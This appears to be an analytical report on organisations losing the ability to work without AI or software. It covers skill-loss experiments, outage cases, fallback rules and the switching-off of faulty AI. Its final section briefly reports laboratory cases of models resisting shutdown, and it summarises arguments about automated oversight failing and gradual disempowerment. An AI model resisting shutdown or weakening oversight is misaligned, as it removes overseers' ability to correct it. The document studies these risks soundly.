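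Bainbridge had expected both manual control and diagnosis to fade without use, but in this experiment manual control lasted well. If the same is true in other industries, a drill in which workers turn valves or fill in forms could make a fallback look stronger than it is. At Colonial, for example, the ability to coordinate a line of pump stations by telephone might be harder to keep than the ability to operate one pump.

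Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had used less automation, so the experiment shows which tasks these pilots found hard but not how much ability they had lost. It also leaves out much of a crew's fallback capacity, because the copilot in the simulator was told not to point out mistakes. On a real flight, a second pilot might have caught some of them.

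### Programmers who learn with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The paper reports the gap as 17%, which matches the averages of 50% and 67% in a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, but not the point scores. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, probably because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

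Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
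| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Programmers who asked the AI for explanations scored about as well as those who worked without AI, or better. But they chose this approach, so they may already have been more eager to learn. The top score comes from only two people.

More than half the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and the no-AI group scored higher at every level of experience. Experienced workers can therefore also miss the chance to learn when their work changes. Similarly, the trainee doctors struggled with paper because they had trained only on digital systems.

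The quiz is a limited guide to what these programmers could do in an outage. They took it right after the tasks, and none of its questions required writing code. In a real outage they could also read Trio's documentation. The result shows that the AI group understood less of what they had just built, but such understanding is only one part of *b*, the unaided output of newer workers.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to simulating an outage. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, some with a coding agent that edited their files directly and the others with a restricted chatbot that offered only short, general snippets. Everyone then answered questions about their own code and added new features, this time with only the restricted chatbot.

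The students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but understood their code much less well. In the second task, they had to add new features without the agent, and they did so only slightly more accurately than the other students. They had better code to start from, but their weaker understanding seems to have offset most of that advantage. Among students who had used the agent, those with more coding knowledge did not do clearly better on the second task.

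A company whose agent fails halfway through a project could face the same problem. It would have a lot of working code, but its programmers would need time to understand it before they could change it safely. The experiment cannot show how much time they would need, because the project was tiny and the students still had some AI help.

People do not always comply when researchers ask them to work without AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway. In the next trial, about a quarter did so despite stricter warnings. Balepur and colleagues limited what the chatbot could do rather than banning AI, partly because participants in other studies had broken such bans. A company that wants to measure its manual capacity would have to check that its staff are not using AI, because any such use would make the result too high.

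### When AI improves unaided work

AI can also teach people skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments that tested people after taking the AI away. Some found that using AI had hurt people's performance, and others found that it had helped.

| Participants | What the AI did | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 school mathematics students | Acted as an ordinary chatbot | Exam scores 17% lower |
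| Another group in the same trial | Gave hints instead of solutions | No detectable loss |
| 1,222 people across several trials | Helped with the task | 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| 120 people | Acted as an unrestricted study aid | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| 211 people | Answered questions on request | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| 968 people | Coached them as they practised empathic conversation | 0.98 standard deviations higher |

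A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations would move an average person ahead of about 61% of the comparison group, while a loss of 0.42 would put that person ahead of about 34%.

The mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues is especially informative because it randomly assigned students to the ordinary chatbot, the hints or no AI. During practice, the chatbot group did 48% better than the group without AI, and the hints group did 127% better. A manager who looked only at work done with AI would have missed the later loss in the chatbot group. The hints probably helped because students still had to solve the problems, although the trial did not directly measure how much of the thinking they did.

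In Contractor and Reyes's trial of 211 people, most of the gain lasted at least a week. The lasting gain was concentrated among people who asked the assistant for explanations, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. This fits Shen and Tamkin's results, but in both studies people chose how to use the assistant.

Engineers often say AI helps them learn. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), they reported understanding unfamiliar code and new concepts faster, while their work shifted from writing code to supervising it. They may well learn concepts faster, but the study relies on self-reports, and someone who can follow an explanation may still be unable to do the task alone.

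An employer could use AI to keep its workers able to do their jobs without it, for example by having a program invent practice cases and comment on a worker's attempts. Casner and colleagues recommended computer simulators for practicing the thinking skills their pilots lacked. The coaching trial suggests this could work, but it tested conversation skills, and none of these experiments used AI to prepare a whole workforce for an outage.

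Fan concludes that the evidence does not support a claim about the whole population in either direction. The study that comes closest to supporting one is the largest in the review that measured learning, in which Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could answer, and their scores fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones. This is what one would expect if many students let AI do their homework, but the study was not an experiment, so other changes may have contributed.

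### Workers who leave

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that the number of call centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, so AI is a plausible but unproven cause.

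The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing employment in the Philippines is still rising and reached about 1.9 million in 2025. That figure covers IT and other business services as well as call centres, so it does not contradict the global decline.

People who change jobs take their skills with them, so the fall in headcount does not measure lost ability. According to Revelio Labs, half of the call centre workers in middle-income countries who leave go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, where many will keep practising those skills. Some could return in an emergency, as Norsk Hydro's pensioners did, but a former employer cannot count on them, and their knowledge of its products goes out of date.

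A global average is also a poor guide to any one company. Revelio Labs' figure would be the same whether every company had cut its staff by about 5% or a few had cut most of theirs and the rest none. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 enquiries a day and used to have 200 people answering 50 each. An AI system now answers 7,000 of them, and the firm has kept only the 60 people it needs for the rest. If the AI fails, the firm can answer 30% of its enquiries, however skilled those 60 people are, whereas the original 200 could have answered them all.

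The AI's share of code is harder to interpret because the total amount of work can grow along with it. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026) covered the October filing in which Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions. Companies in very different positions could report that same share. The following table shows two such companies, where engineers at each wrote 100 changes a month before AI.

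| Company | Changes by engineers now | Changes by AI now | AI share | Share of current output possible by hand, if skills are intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 90% | 100% |
| B | 100 | 900 | 90% | 10% |

Company A's engineers write a tenth as much code as before, so they are more likely to lose skill. Company B's engineers still write as much code as before, but without AI they could produce only a small part of the company's current output. Unless Company B has come to depend on the extra output, it might still cope well, since it could do everything it did before AI.

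The 90% figure also does not measure how well Anthropic's engineers understand the code. An engineer who plans a change, reads the result and corrects it keeps some of the skills needed to write it, while one who approves it unread may not. Anthropic would have to test its engineers without Claude to find out what they can do alone.

### Skills that return and skills no longer needed

People may regain a rusty skill faster than a beginner could learn it. This is a common experience and may explain the Norwegian result, but the trial did not track recovery day by day. Quick recovery helps more in a long outage. Suppose staff start at 50% of normal output, improve steadily to 90% over ten days, and then stay there. Their output averages 54% over a two-day outage and 80% over a 20-day one. Quick recovery helps firms with many veterans most, because someone who never learned the task has less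 to recover.

Regular practice avoids the slow start but takes working time. Armed forces have long faced this problem, because soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes the same difficulty with manual skills that operators of automated systems rarely need.

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact wording of commands will matter less as AI tools spread, while reading code, finding faults and understanding concepts will still matter for checking what AI produces. Working with AI is also a skill, and *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of software developers, found that seniority did not reliably predict it. One participant's company now judges job candidates partly on the quality of their prompts. That makes sense for everyday work, but if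 the company stops testing whether candidates can also program unaided, it may hire people who add little to its ability to work through an AI outage.

An organisation can safely let a skill lapse if the work can wait until the AI is available again. A software company can usually postpone a new feature for a week, but if a service its customers are using breaks during an AI outage, the company needs someone who can find the fault without AI.

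## Laws and rules that require a manual mode

US airline rules require pilots to train in flying by hand, and the regulator encourages them to practise this on ordinary flights. EU and UK financial rules require firms to keep important services going through an outage or restore them in time, but let the firms choose how. The EU's AI Act will require that people can stop a high-risk AI system, but not that anyone can do its work afterwards. A US law of December 2019 ordered only a study of manual and other non-digital controls for the power grid.

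### Why an organisation may keep too little fallback capacity

An organisation pays for drills, spare staff and hand-operated equipment every year, but benefits only if its systems fail. Much of the harm from a failure falls on other people. The 2023 NATS failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers, and drivers who had no contract with Colonial found gas stations out of fuel.

In this invented example, a payments company has a 5% chance each year of a severe outage. A manual fallback would cost £1 million a year and prevent 60% of the losses.

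| | Company | Customers and public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in an outage without the fallback | £10m | £40m | £50m |
| Loss the fallback would prevent | £6m | £24m | £30m |
| Average saving per year (5%) | £0.3m | £1.2m | £1.5m |
| Yearly cost of the fallback | £1m | – | £1m |
| Average yearly gain or loss | −£0.7m | +£1.2m | +£0.5m |

The company has no financial reason to keep a manual fallback because it would lose money on it, although society as a whole would gain. The company would break even only if it expected an outage at least every six years, while society would break even with one every 30 years.

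The company's managers may have even less reason to pay. If the chance of an outage is 5% each year, someone who runs the company for four years has an 81% chance of leaving before one happens.

Liability could narrow the gap. The company would keep the fallback if it had to compensate others for at least £23.3 million of their £40 million loss, or about 58%. But people who lose a few hours each rarely sue, and the passengers who did sue CrowdStrike lost because federal airline law overrode their claims. Customers could also pay more for a supplier with a better fallback, but they usually can't see how good the fallback is until they need it. The gap is smaller for a manufacturer such as Norsk Hydro, which bore much of the loss itself in missed sales.

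More fallback capacity is not always worth its cost, even to society as a whole. Suppose the payments company could prevent 80% of the losses instead of 60% by spending another £2 million a year. The extra spending would save an average of only £0.5 million a year.

### Being able to stop and being able to carry on

A law can require that people be able to stop a system, or that they be able to do its work once it has stopped. A factory with an emergency stop button on every machine meets the first requirement even if nobody there can make its products by hand.

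| Rules | Ability to stop the system | Ability to work without it | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airline rules and guidance | Required | Required of pilots | Required in training, encouraged on ordinary flights |
| US grid law of 2019 | Not covered | Studied but not required | None required of utilities |
| EU and UK financial rules | Not the main concern | Required for important services, by any means | Required, but need not include manual work |
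| EU AI Act | Required for high-risk systems | Not required | Cover the AI system, not work without it |

The federal pipeline rule in the Colonial case comes somewhere in between, since it covers communication during manual operation but sets no minimum output.

### Manual flying on US airlines

An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for a repair, so its pilots must be able to keep flying without the automation. Federal training rules require airline pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, including slow flight, flight with unreliable airspeed readings, recovery from a stall or a bounced landing, and an instrument approach with a simulated engine failure.

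The FAA's advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) goes further but has no legal force. It says that pilots must be able to fly by hand at any time, even for an entire flight, and that on average they do so for only a small part of their flying time, usually take-off and landing. It therefore recommends that airlines encourage manual flying on ordinary flights, including whole departures and arrivals. It also recommends that pilots practise with different combinations of the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director, since any of these may fail while the others still work.

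The circular also addresses the weakness Casner and colleagues found in their simulator, where pilots controlled the aircraft well but lost track of where they were. It treats manual flying as a combination of physical, mental and communication skills, and links manual flying errors in unusual situations to poor mental skills. The FAA warns that familiar exercises may not measure a pilot's underlying ability. As a better test, it suggests a surprise visual approach from 20 miles out, flown by hand without a flight director, automatic throttle or guidance from air traffic control.

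According to a summary in *Audit Reports*, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand and had no sufficient process for assessing their manual skills. PBS reported in *Report government not ensuring airline pilots skills are sharp* that two of the nine airlines the auditors visited discouraged manual flying in normal conditions.

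The audit came six years before the circular, so it cannot show whether the advice worked. But without a count of manual flying from before 2022, the FAA would have trouble showing any improvement since then. The training rules make it likely that every airline pilot has some recent manual practice, at least in a simulator. Most of the hospitals and companies in the earlier cases could not assume the same of their staff.

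New automation may also reduce the practice pilots get on routine flights. In October 2026 the FAA proposed conditions for an automatic take-off system on an Embraer passenger jet (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*). If a pilot normally flies by hand for two minutes after take-off and three before landing, automating the take-off could remove up to 40% of that hand-flying. Airlines could avoid this loss by having pilots take off manually some of the time.

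### The US study of manual controls for the grid

The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act became law in December 2019 as section 5726 of the defence act for fiscal year 2020. The government was to study how "retro" technology could isolate the grid's most important controls, according to *King Legislation Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks*, from Senator King's office.

The law gave the Energy Department 180 days, until mid-June 2020, to start a two-year pilot programme at its national laboratories. The programme was to look for new kinds of security weakness and evaluate technology for defending control systems, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. Utility Dive reported that this technology would include "analog and nondigital control systems" and that the department would have to report its findings to Congress.

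Participation was voluntary for companies. *Senate Report 116-71* shows that a U.S. Senate committee also narrowed the bill to owners and operators of infrastructure identified under a 2013 executive order on cybersecurity. No utility had to install a manual switch, keep a crew or test running a substation by hand.

According to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*, the law also required a working group to help develop a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering". Cyber-informed engineering means designing equipment so that an attacker who controls its software can do only limited damage. The department published the strategy in June 2022.

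Such designs can make an attack less harmful without creating a fallback. A mechanical limit on a pump's speed protects the pump from a hacker, but operators cannot use it to run the pump when the control room is down. Ukrainian crews restored power by closing their breakers with handles, but the handles did nothing to keep the attackers out. A study of non-digital controls could support either purpose, so the law is not evidence that American utilities can operate more of the grid by hand than they could in 2019.

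### Resilience rules for banks and insurers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It requires them to have plans for continuing critical work through an IT failure, and most must test those plans at least once a year. The tests include switching from the main systems to the backups. All but the smallest firms must keep spare IT capacity, and firms need a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function.

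Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, focus on results. Their rules, which took effect in March 2022, require a firm to identify its important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, which is the most disruption the service can suffer before the harm becomes unacceptable. The firm must express this tolerance at least partly as a length of time. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances during "severe but plausible" disruptions.

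Neither set of rules requires a firm to work by hand. A bank can comply by using a second data centre, a different supplier, a team of clerks or some combination of these. The British rules also require firms to test whether they could stay within their tolerances, but the test may be a paper exercise, a simulation or an exercise with live systems. A firm could pass a paper exercise by assuming that its call centre would take over, even if the centre had become what Shelby calls a fictional fallback.

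The British approach addresses the problem in the payments example because it requires a firm to consider harm to its customers and to the financial system as well as its own losses. It also lets firms avoid paying for more manual capacity than the public needs. Suppose an insurer decides that urgent claims must not wait more than three days and estimates that a serious IT failure could take ten days to repair. If 15% of its claims are urgent, a team that can process 20% of all claims by hand can keep up with the urgent ones. The rest can wait, provided the insurer can identify the urgent claims without its computers.

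It is hard to tell how well these rules work. Both have been fully in force for less than two years, and firms do not have to publish how much work they could do without their main systems. A bank that recovers quickly from an outage may have prepared because of the rules, or may have had good engineers anyway. Regulators could learn more by having every firm report, after each exercise, what share of normal work its staff completed and how long they kept it up.

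### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text as revised in July 2026. Four of its provisions bear on what happens when people need to stop such a system:

- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system decide not to use it, override its output, or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure.
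- Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It names technical redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan, as one possible way to achieve this.
- Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must suspend use if they have reason to think it presents certain serious risks.
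- Article 27 requires public bodies and some companies to describe what they will do if the system threatens people's fundamental rights.

An organisation may therefore have a legal duty to stop its AI system but no duty to keep anything that can replace it. Backups are optional under Article 15, so the developer can make the system robust in other ways. A fail-safe plan might also only shut the system down. Article 27 comes closer to requiring a fallback plan, but it does not specify how much work the organisation must be able to do without the system.

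An agency can meet a requirement for competent human oversight and still have too few staff to work manually. Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to decide 5,000 cases a day, and ten officials check a sample. If each official could decide 20 cases a day without AI, the agency could handle 200 a day during an outage, or 4% of the usual number, and most applicants would have to wait.

The Act's testing and risk rules do not fill this gap. Developers must test high-risk systems before selling them, but these tests cover the AI, not the customer's ability to work without it. Osborne Clarke's text also limits the developer's risk management to risks the developer can reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. This excludes the risk that a customer has dismissed too many clerks to manage without the system.

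Some systems that an organisation depends on will fall outside the high-risk rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which made the July changes, AI meant solely for efficiency, automation or convenience does not perform a safety function. AI that only schedules deliveries on a gas network would therefore probably not count as a safety component, although Colonial's experience suggests that a pipeline cannot run for long without its scheduling software.

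The same regulation postponed the high-risk requirements, mainly because technical standards and national supervision were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private company that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting these requirements.

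The standards for high-risk AI are still late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one as published, which covers how developers manage quality. Since the requirements do not yet apply, nobody can measure their effect. The December 2025 advice from CISA and its partners comes closer to a manual-mode rule, but it is voluntary.

### Objections to requiring a manual mode

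Operating a system manually can be more dangerous than shutting it down. A crew running a high-pressure pipeline by telephone for the first time could damage it, while a controlled shutdown leaves the fuel safely in the pipe. Bainbridge preferred automatic shutdown for processes that were simple and cheap to stop. Even in aviation, the FAA accepts that some conditions and airspace procedures require the autopilot because they demand precise flying.

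This is a good argument against requiring every organisation to work by hand at full speed. It is weaker where stopping is dangerous, as for an aircraft in flight or a hospital with intensive care patients. Between these extremes, a rule could require a reduced service. British controllers worked safely in 2023 because NATS cut traffic to a level they could handle, and Colonial ran a few smaller lines while the main ones stayed shut.

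Drills also carry risks. Staff who switch a real service to manual operation may make mistakes that the software would have prevented, and hospitals can lose track of doses when they move between paper and screens. In another invented example, a plant has a 5% chance of an outage each year. Regular drills would reduce the chance of an accident during an outage from 40% to 20%, preventing an average of 0.01 accidents a year. If each drill has a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident, monthly drills would cause an average of 0.012 a year, more than they prevent. Quarterly drills would cause 0.004, so they would be worthwhile if they preserved skills equally well.

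Simulators avoid most of this danger, which is one reason airlines use them so much. On real flights, the FAA lets the captain decide whether to practise, and the captain should consider the weather, traffic, terrain, the crew's experience and the condition of the aircraft. It advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. A quota could tempt a pilot who was short of hours to fly by hand in poor conditions. But when practice is left to judgement, pilots and airlines can always find a reason to postpone it.

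The objection about cost is harder to answer, because money spent on people is not available for a second system. Suppose the payments company could buy a backup system for the same £1 million a year as its manual fallback. The backup prevents the whole loss when it works, but a common fault sometimes disables it along with the main system. If *x* is the share of outages in which that happens, the average yearly saving to everyone is

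**£2.5 million × (1 − *x*)**

The manual fallback saves £1.5 million, so the backup is better if *x* is below 0.4. If *x* is 0.1, the remaining losses average £0.25 million a year, and adding the manual fallback to the backup would cost far more than it saved. In that case, a law requiring manual capacity would waste money.

But companies can badly underestimate *x*. The NATS backup ran the same code as the main system and failed on the same flight plan, while the malware at Maersk reached every domain controller that was switched on. For those faults, *x* was close to 1. A regulator that lets companies choose between people and backup systems therefore needs to know which software, suppliers, networks and power connections the backup shares with the main system. An exercise that only switches off the main system would not reveal a fault that disables both.

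## Whether a faulty AI system can be switched off when no manual mode remains

An AI system with no lasting goals will not try to stop people from switching it off. But if nobody else can do its work, people may leave it running despite a fault, because switching it off could do more harm than the fault does. The outages at Colonial and NATS show that organisations can have far too little capacity to do their software's work manually. Researchers disagree about whether organisations will come to depend on AI so heavily that serious faults go uncorrected.

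### The argument from dependence

The argument has four steps:

1. An AI system without lasting goals does not resist correction, so people can stop it when it fails.
2. Stopping the system also stops its work.
3. If nobody else can do that work, stopping may cost more than tolerating the fault.
4. The organisation therefore leaves the faulty system running.

The claim about resistance is plausible for software such as a shift planner. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that even a system that would score better by running longer does not necessarily resist shutdown. To do so, it must also have learned to act on that advantage and have an available action that affects the switch. Some models have resisted shutdown in laboratory experiments, but Perez, a law professor, cautions in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that these experiments show only that resistance is possible, not that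 it is common. Perez adds that a model only produces output, which a separate program turns into actions. Whoever controls that program can cancel its passwords or close its accounts, whatever the model produces.

Switching off an AI system stops the work it does, but sometimes people are still doing the same work themselves. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from Epic meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. A hospital could switch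 the tool off and lose little, because its doctors still diagnosed sepsis themselves.

Most evidence that stopping can be very costly comes from failures of ordinary software, like those at Colonial and NATS. No comparable figures exist for an organisation that has lost an AI system it relied on for years.

There is also no good evidence of how often dependence has kept a faulty AI system running. Perez had two language models code reports of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop would have been feasible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional authority for economic and informational harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and AI agents. He did not treat the lack of a replacement as a separate cause, so his figures are not evidence for or against the argument.

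### Choosing to stop a system that still runs

In a visible outage, the work has already stopped and managers only have to decide how to cope. When a fault is suspected, the system is still running and somebody has to choose to stop it. Stopping it causes immediate harm that is easily traced to that person, while the harm from the fault may be spread over thousands of decisions that each look normal.

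Shelby gives the example of a lender whose AI model gradually becomes less accurate at scoring loan applications after the lender moves into a new group of customers. Every application still gets an answer on time, so the usual monitoring shows no problem. He recommends catching this by regularly testing the model on cases with known answers and deciding in advance how many errors count as a failure. This is harder when the model belongs to an outside supplier, who may change it without notice.

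People may not stop a machine even when the danger is plain and stopping it would cause little trouble. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, in which a man was caught in an escalator and riders walked past him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. An AI fault is far harder to see, and an employee who suspects one may not know who is allowed to stop the system.

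A simple rule shows how fallback capacity affects the decision. Let *p* be the chance that the fault is real and *f* the extra harm a real fault does each day. Let *c* be the extra harm each day from working without the system. Both are measured against a healthy system. On average, stopping does less harm if

***p* > *c* / *f***

When people can take over the work manually, switching off an AI system does little harm, so a weak suspicion of a fault is enough to justify it. If switching the system off would do more harm than leaving it running with the fault, switching it off is the worse choice even when everyone is certain the fault exists.

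The rule can also favor switching a system off when the fallback is poor. Colonial stopped its pipeline on a suspicion, and Blount thought even a 1% chance justified this, which implies that he judged the possible harm to be more than 100 times the harm from stopping. Operators who depend on a system are most likely to leave it running when its fault does moderate, steady harm.

### A hospital that schedules its staff with AI

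Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to fill 1,000 shifts a day. When the system works properly, 10 of those shifts lack someone with a skill the ward needs. After a fault develops, 30 do. The schedule still looks complete because every shift has someone assigned to it.

A manager who checks 50 shifts a day would find an average of 1.5 bad ones with the fault and 0.5 without it, and could not tell the difference after one day. Over two weeks the expected totals are 21 and 7, which is fairly clear evidence. But the checker must be able to recognise a badly staffed shift, so a hospital that has lost its experienced schedulers may also take longer to notice the fault.

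On the first day of using AI, the hospital still has the 12 people who used to do the scheduling. They can fill all 1,000 shifts by hand, leaving 16 badly staffed. Five years later, only three of them remain. Even if they are as good as ever, they can fill just 250 shifts, with four badly staffed. Ward managers fill the other 750 and staff one in ten badly, which brings the total to 79 badly staffed shifts.

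| Response to the fault | Bad shifts a day, first day | Bad shifts a day, after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the AI running | 30 | 30 |
| Stop it completely | 16 | 79 |
| Schedule 250 shifts by hand and leave the rest to the AI | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Return to an earlier version without the fault | No earlier version | 13 |

On the first day, *c* is 6 and *f* is 20, so the hospital should stop the system if the fault seems at least 30% likely. After five years, the AI is no worse and no harder to switch off, but *c* has risen to 69, and a complete stop would more than double the number of bad shifts.

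Switching the AI off completely would do less harm than the fault only if the hospital had people who could schedule about 830 shifts by hand, which is the work of ten of the original 12 schedulers. A partial stop helps with any number of schedulers, because each shift they take over is less likely to be badly staffed. They could start with intensive care, where a missing skill is most dangerous. A partial stop requires a system that the hospital can switch off for some wards only, so the hospital should ask for that option when it buys the system.

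Hospitals often publish schedules weeks ahead, so after a complete stop staff could work from the published schedule, much as staff at Maersk worked from old bookings. They would still have to cover for sick colleagues, and the faulty entries would stay in the schedule until someone found them. Perez likewise points out that stopping an AI agent does not undo the messages it has sent or the records it has changed.

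The hospital could also leave the AI running only until it had hired and trained nine schedulers, and then switch it off. If that took 60 days, the delay would cause 1,200 extra bad shifts. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organisations often expect human ability to return by itself once they remove an AI system, even though they may be short of skilled staff and of knowledge that nobody wrote down. If every hospital in the region had let its schedulers go, this one might find nobody to hire and nobody to teach new schedulers.

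According to Perez, Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using it and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. Few customers could have come to depend on a model they had used for three days, and other models were still available. The same order might have been much harder to carry out five years after release.

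### Substitutes for a manual mode

An organisation without enough people may still have other ways to replace a faulty AI system. Each covers some failures and not others.

| Substitute | Failure it covers | Failure it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the model | A fault that arrived with an update | A flaw in every version; loss of the data centre |
| Another supplier's model | A fault, outage or legal ban that affects one supplier | A flaw both models share; loss of a data centre both use |
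| Conventional software | A flaw in any AI model | A common-mode failure in data or logins that it shares with the AI |
| Reduced service | Any of these, for the most urgent work | A long failure, or work that cannot wait |
| AI that helps with the repair | A fault that people are slow to find | A flaw it shares with the faulty system; loss of its own data centre |

Returning to an earlier version is the easiest option if the supplier still offers one. In the hospital, last year's version might leave 13 bad shifts instead of 10 because it predates recent changes to the wards. But if the flaw has been there from the start, the number would be about 33, worse than doing nothing. Staff would have to find out when the fault began to know which figure applied.

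The outages of September 2026 showed that a second supplier can fail at the same time as the first. Two models can also make the same mistake if a customer gives them the same bad data. If the hospital's staff records list expired qualifications as current, any model that uses those records may assign the wrong nurse. Shelby suggests building a layer between a firm's own software and the model, so that engineers can change suppliers without rewriting everything.

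Once somebody had worked out what was wrong, conventional software could fix that fault without a shutdown. A short program could check the expiry dates of each nurse's qualifications and reject unsuitable shifts. For some other tasks, conventional software could replace the AI entirely. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as the risk of reoffending, and found that most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Writing a diagnosis or answering an unusual complaint would be much harder to reduce to fixed rules.

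Reducing the service lets a small staff cover a larger share of the work, but that may not be enough. If the hospital postponed planned operations and needed to fill only 600 shifts a day, its three schedulers would fill 250 and ward managers would fill the other 350. About 39 shifts would be badly staffed, which is still more than with the faulty AI at full volume, and patients would have to wait for their operations. The harm that stopping can do was also a concern in California's vetoed AI safety bill, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

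AI could also shorten the repair by searching the records for a pattern in the bad shifts or by testing a corrected version. Narayanan and Kapoor are hopeful about such methods and suggest having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is more worried, and argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that if AI systems become more sophisticated than people, the systems that oversee them will also have to be automated and may develop the same problems. His concern applies less to a scheduling fault, where people could check the repaired system by counting bad shifts, than to cases where people can no longer judge the result.

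### Forecasts of growing dependence

The hospital could rebuild its scheduling team. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies might not be able to recover this way. They think economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people's work and cooperation. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive. If AI takes over most of the work, that reason weakens, and voting or choosing what to buy may also have less effect.

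"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that competition will push firms to reduce human supervision, because those that insist on it will lose business to firms that let AI decide faster and more cheaply. The paper also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. The number of people able to do the work manually could then start to fall before AI is good enough to replace them, since few people train for a job that may soon disappear. All of this could happen without an AI system planning it or seeking power.

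Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with people's influence over society, which is distinct from fallback capacity. A country might keep plenty of skilled workers and still lose control of its institutions, or lose the skills while its government could still order one AI system replaced with another. But the two are connected, because a government has less freedom to restrict AI if hospitals and tax offices cannot run without it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, since firms have more reason to get around such rules as they become more expensive.

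Christiano describes a more sudden danger, a "correlated automation failure" in which many AI systems fail together. He expects that society will eventually be unable to recover from such a failure. A war or cyberattack might cause the first failures, which would then expose other systems to conditions they weren't trained for. Reducing dependence on these systems beforehand might be very expensive, and countries that tried to slow down would fall behind economically and militarily. He adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, there may never be a medium-sized one to warn them.

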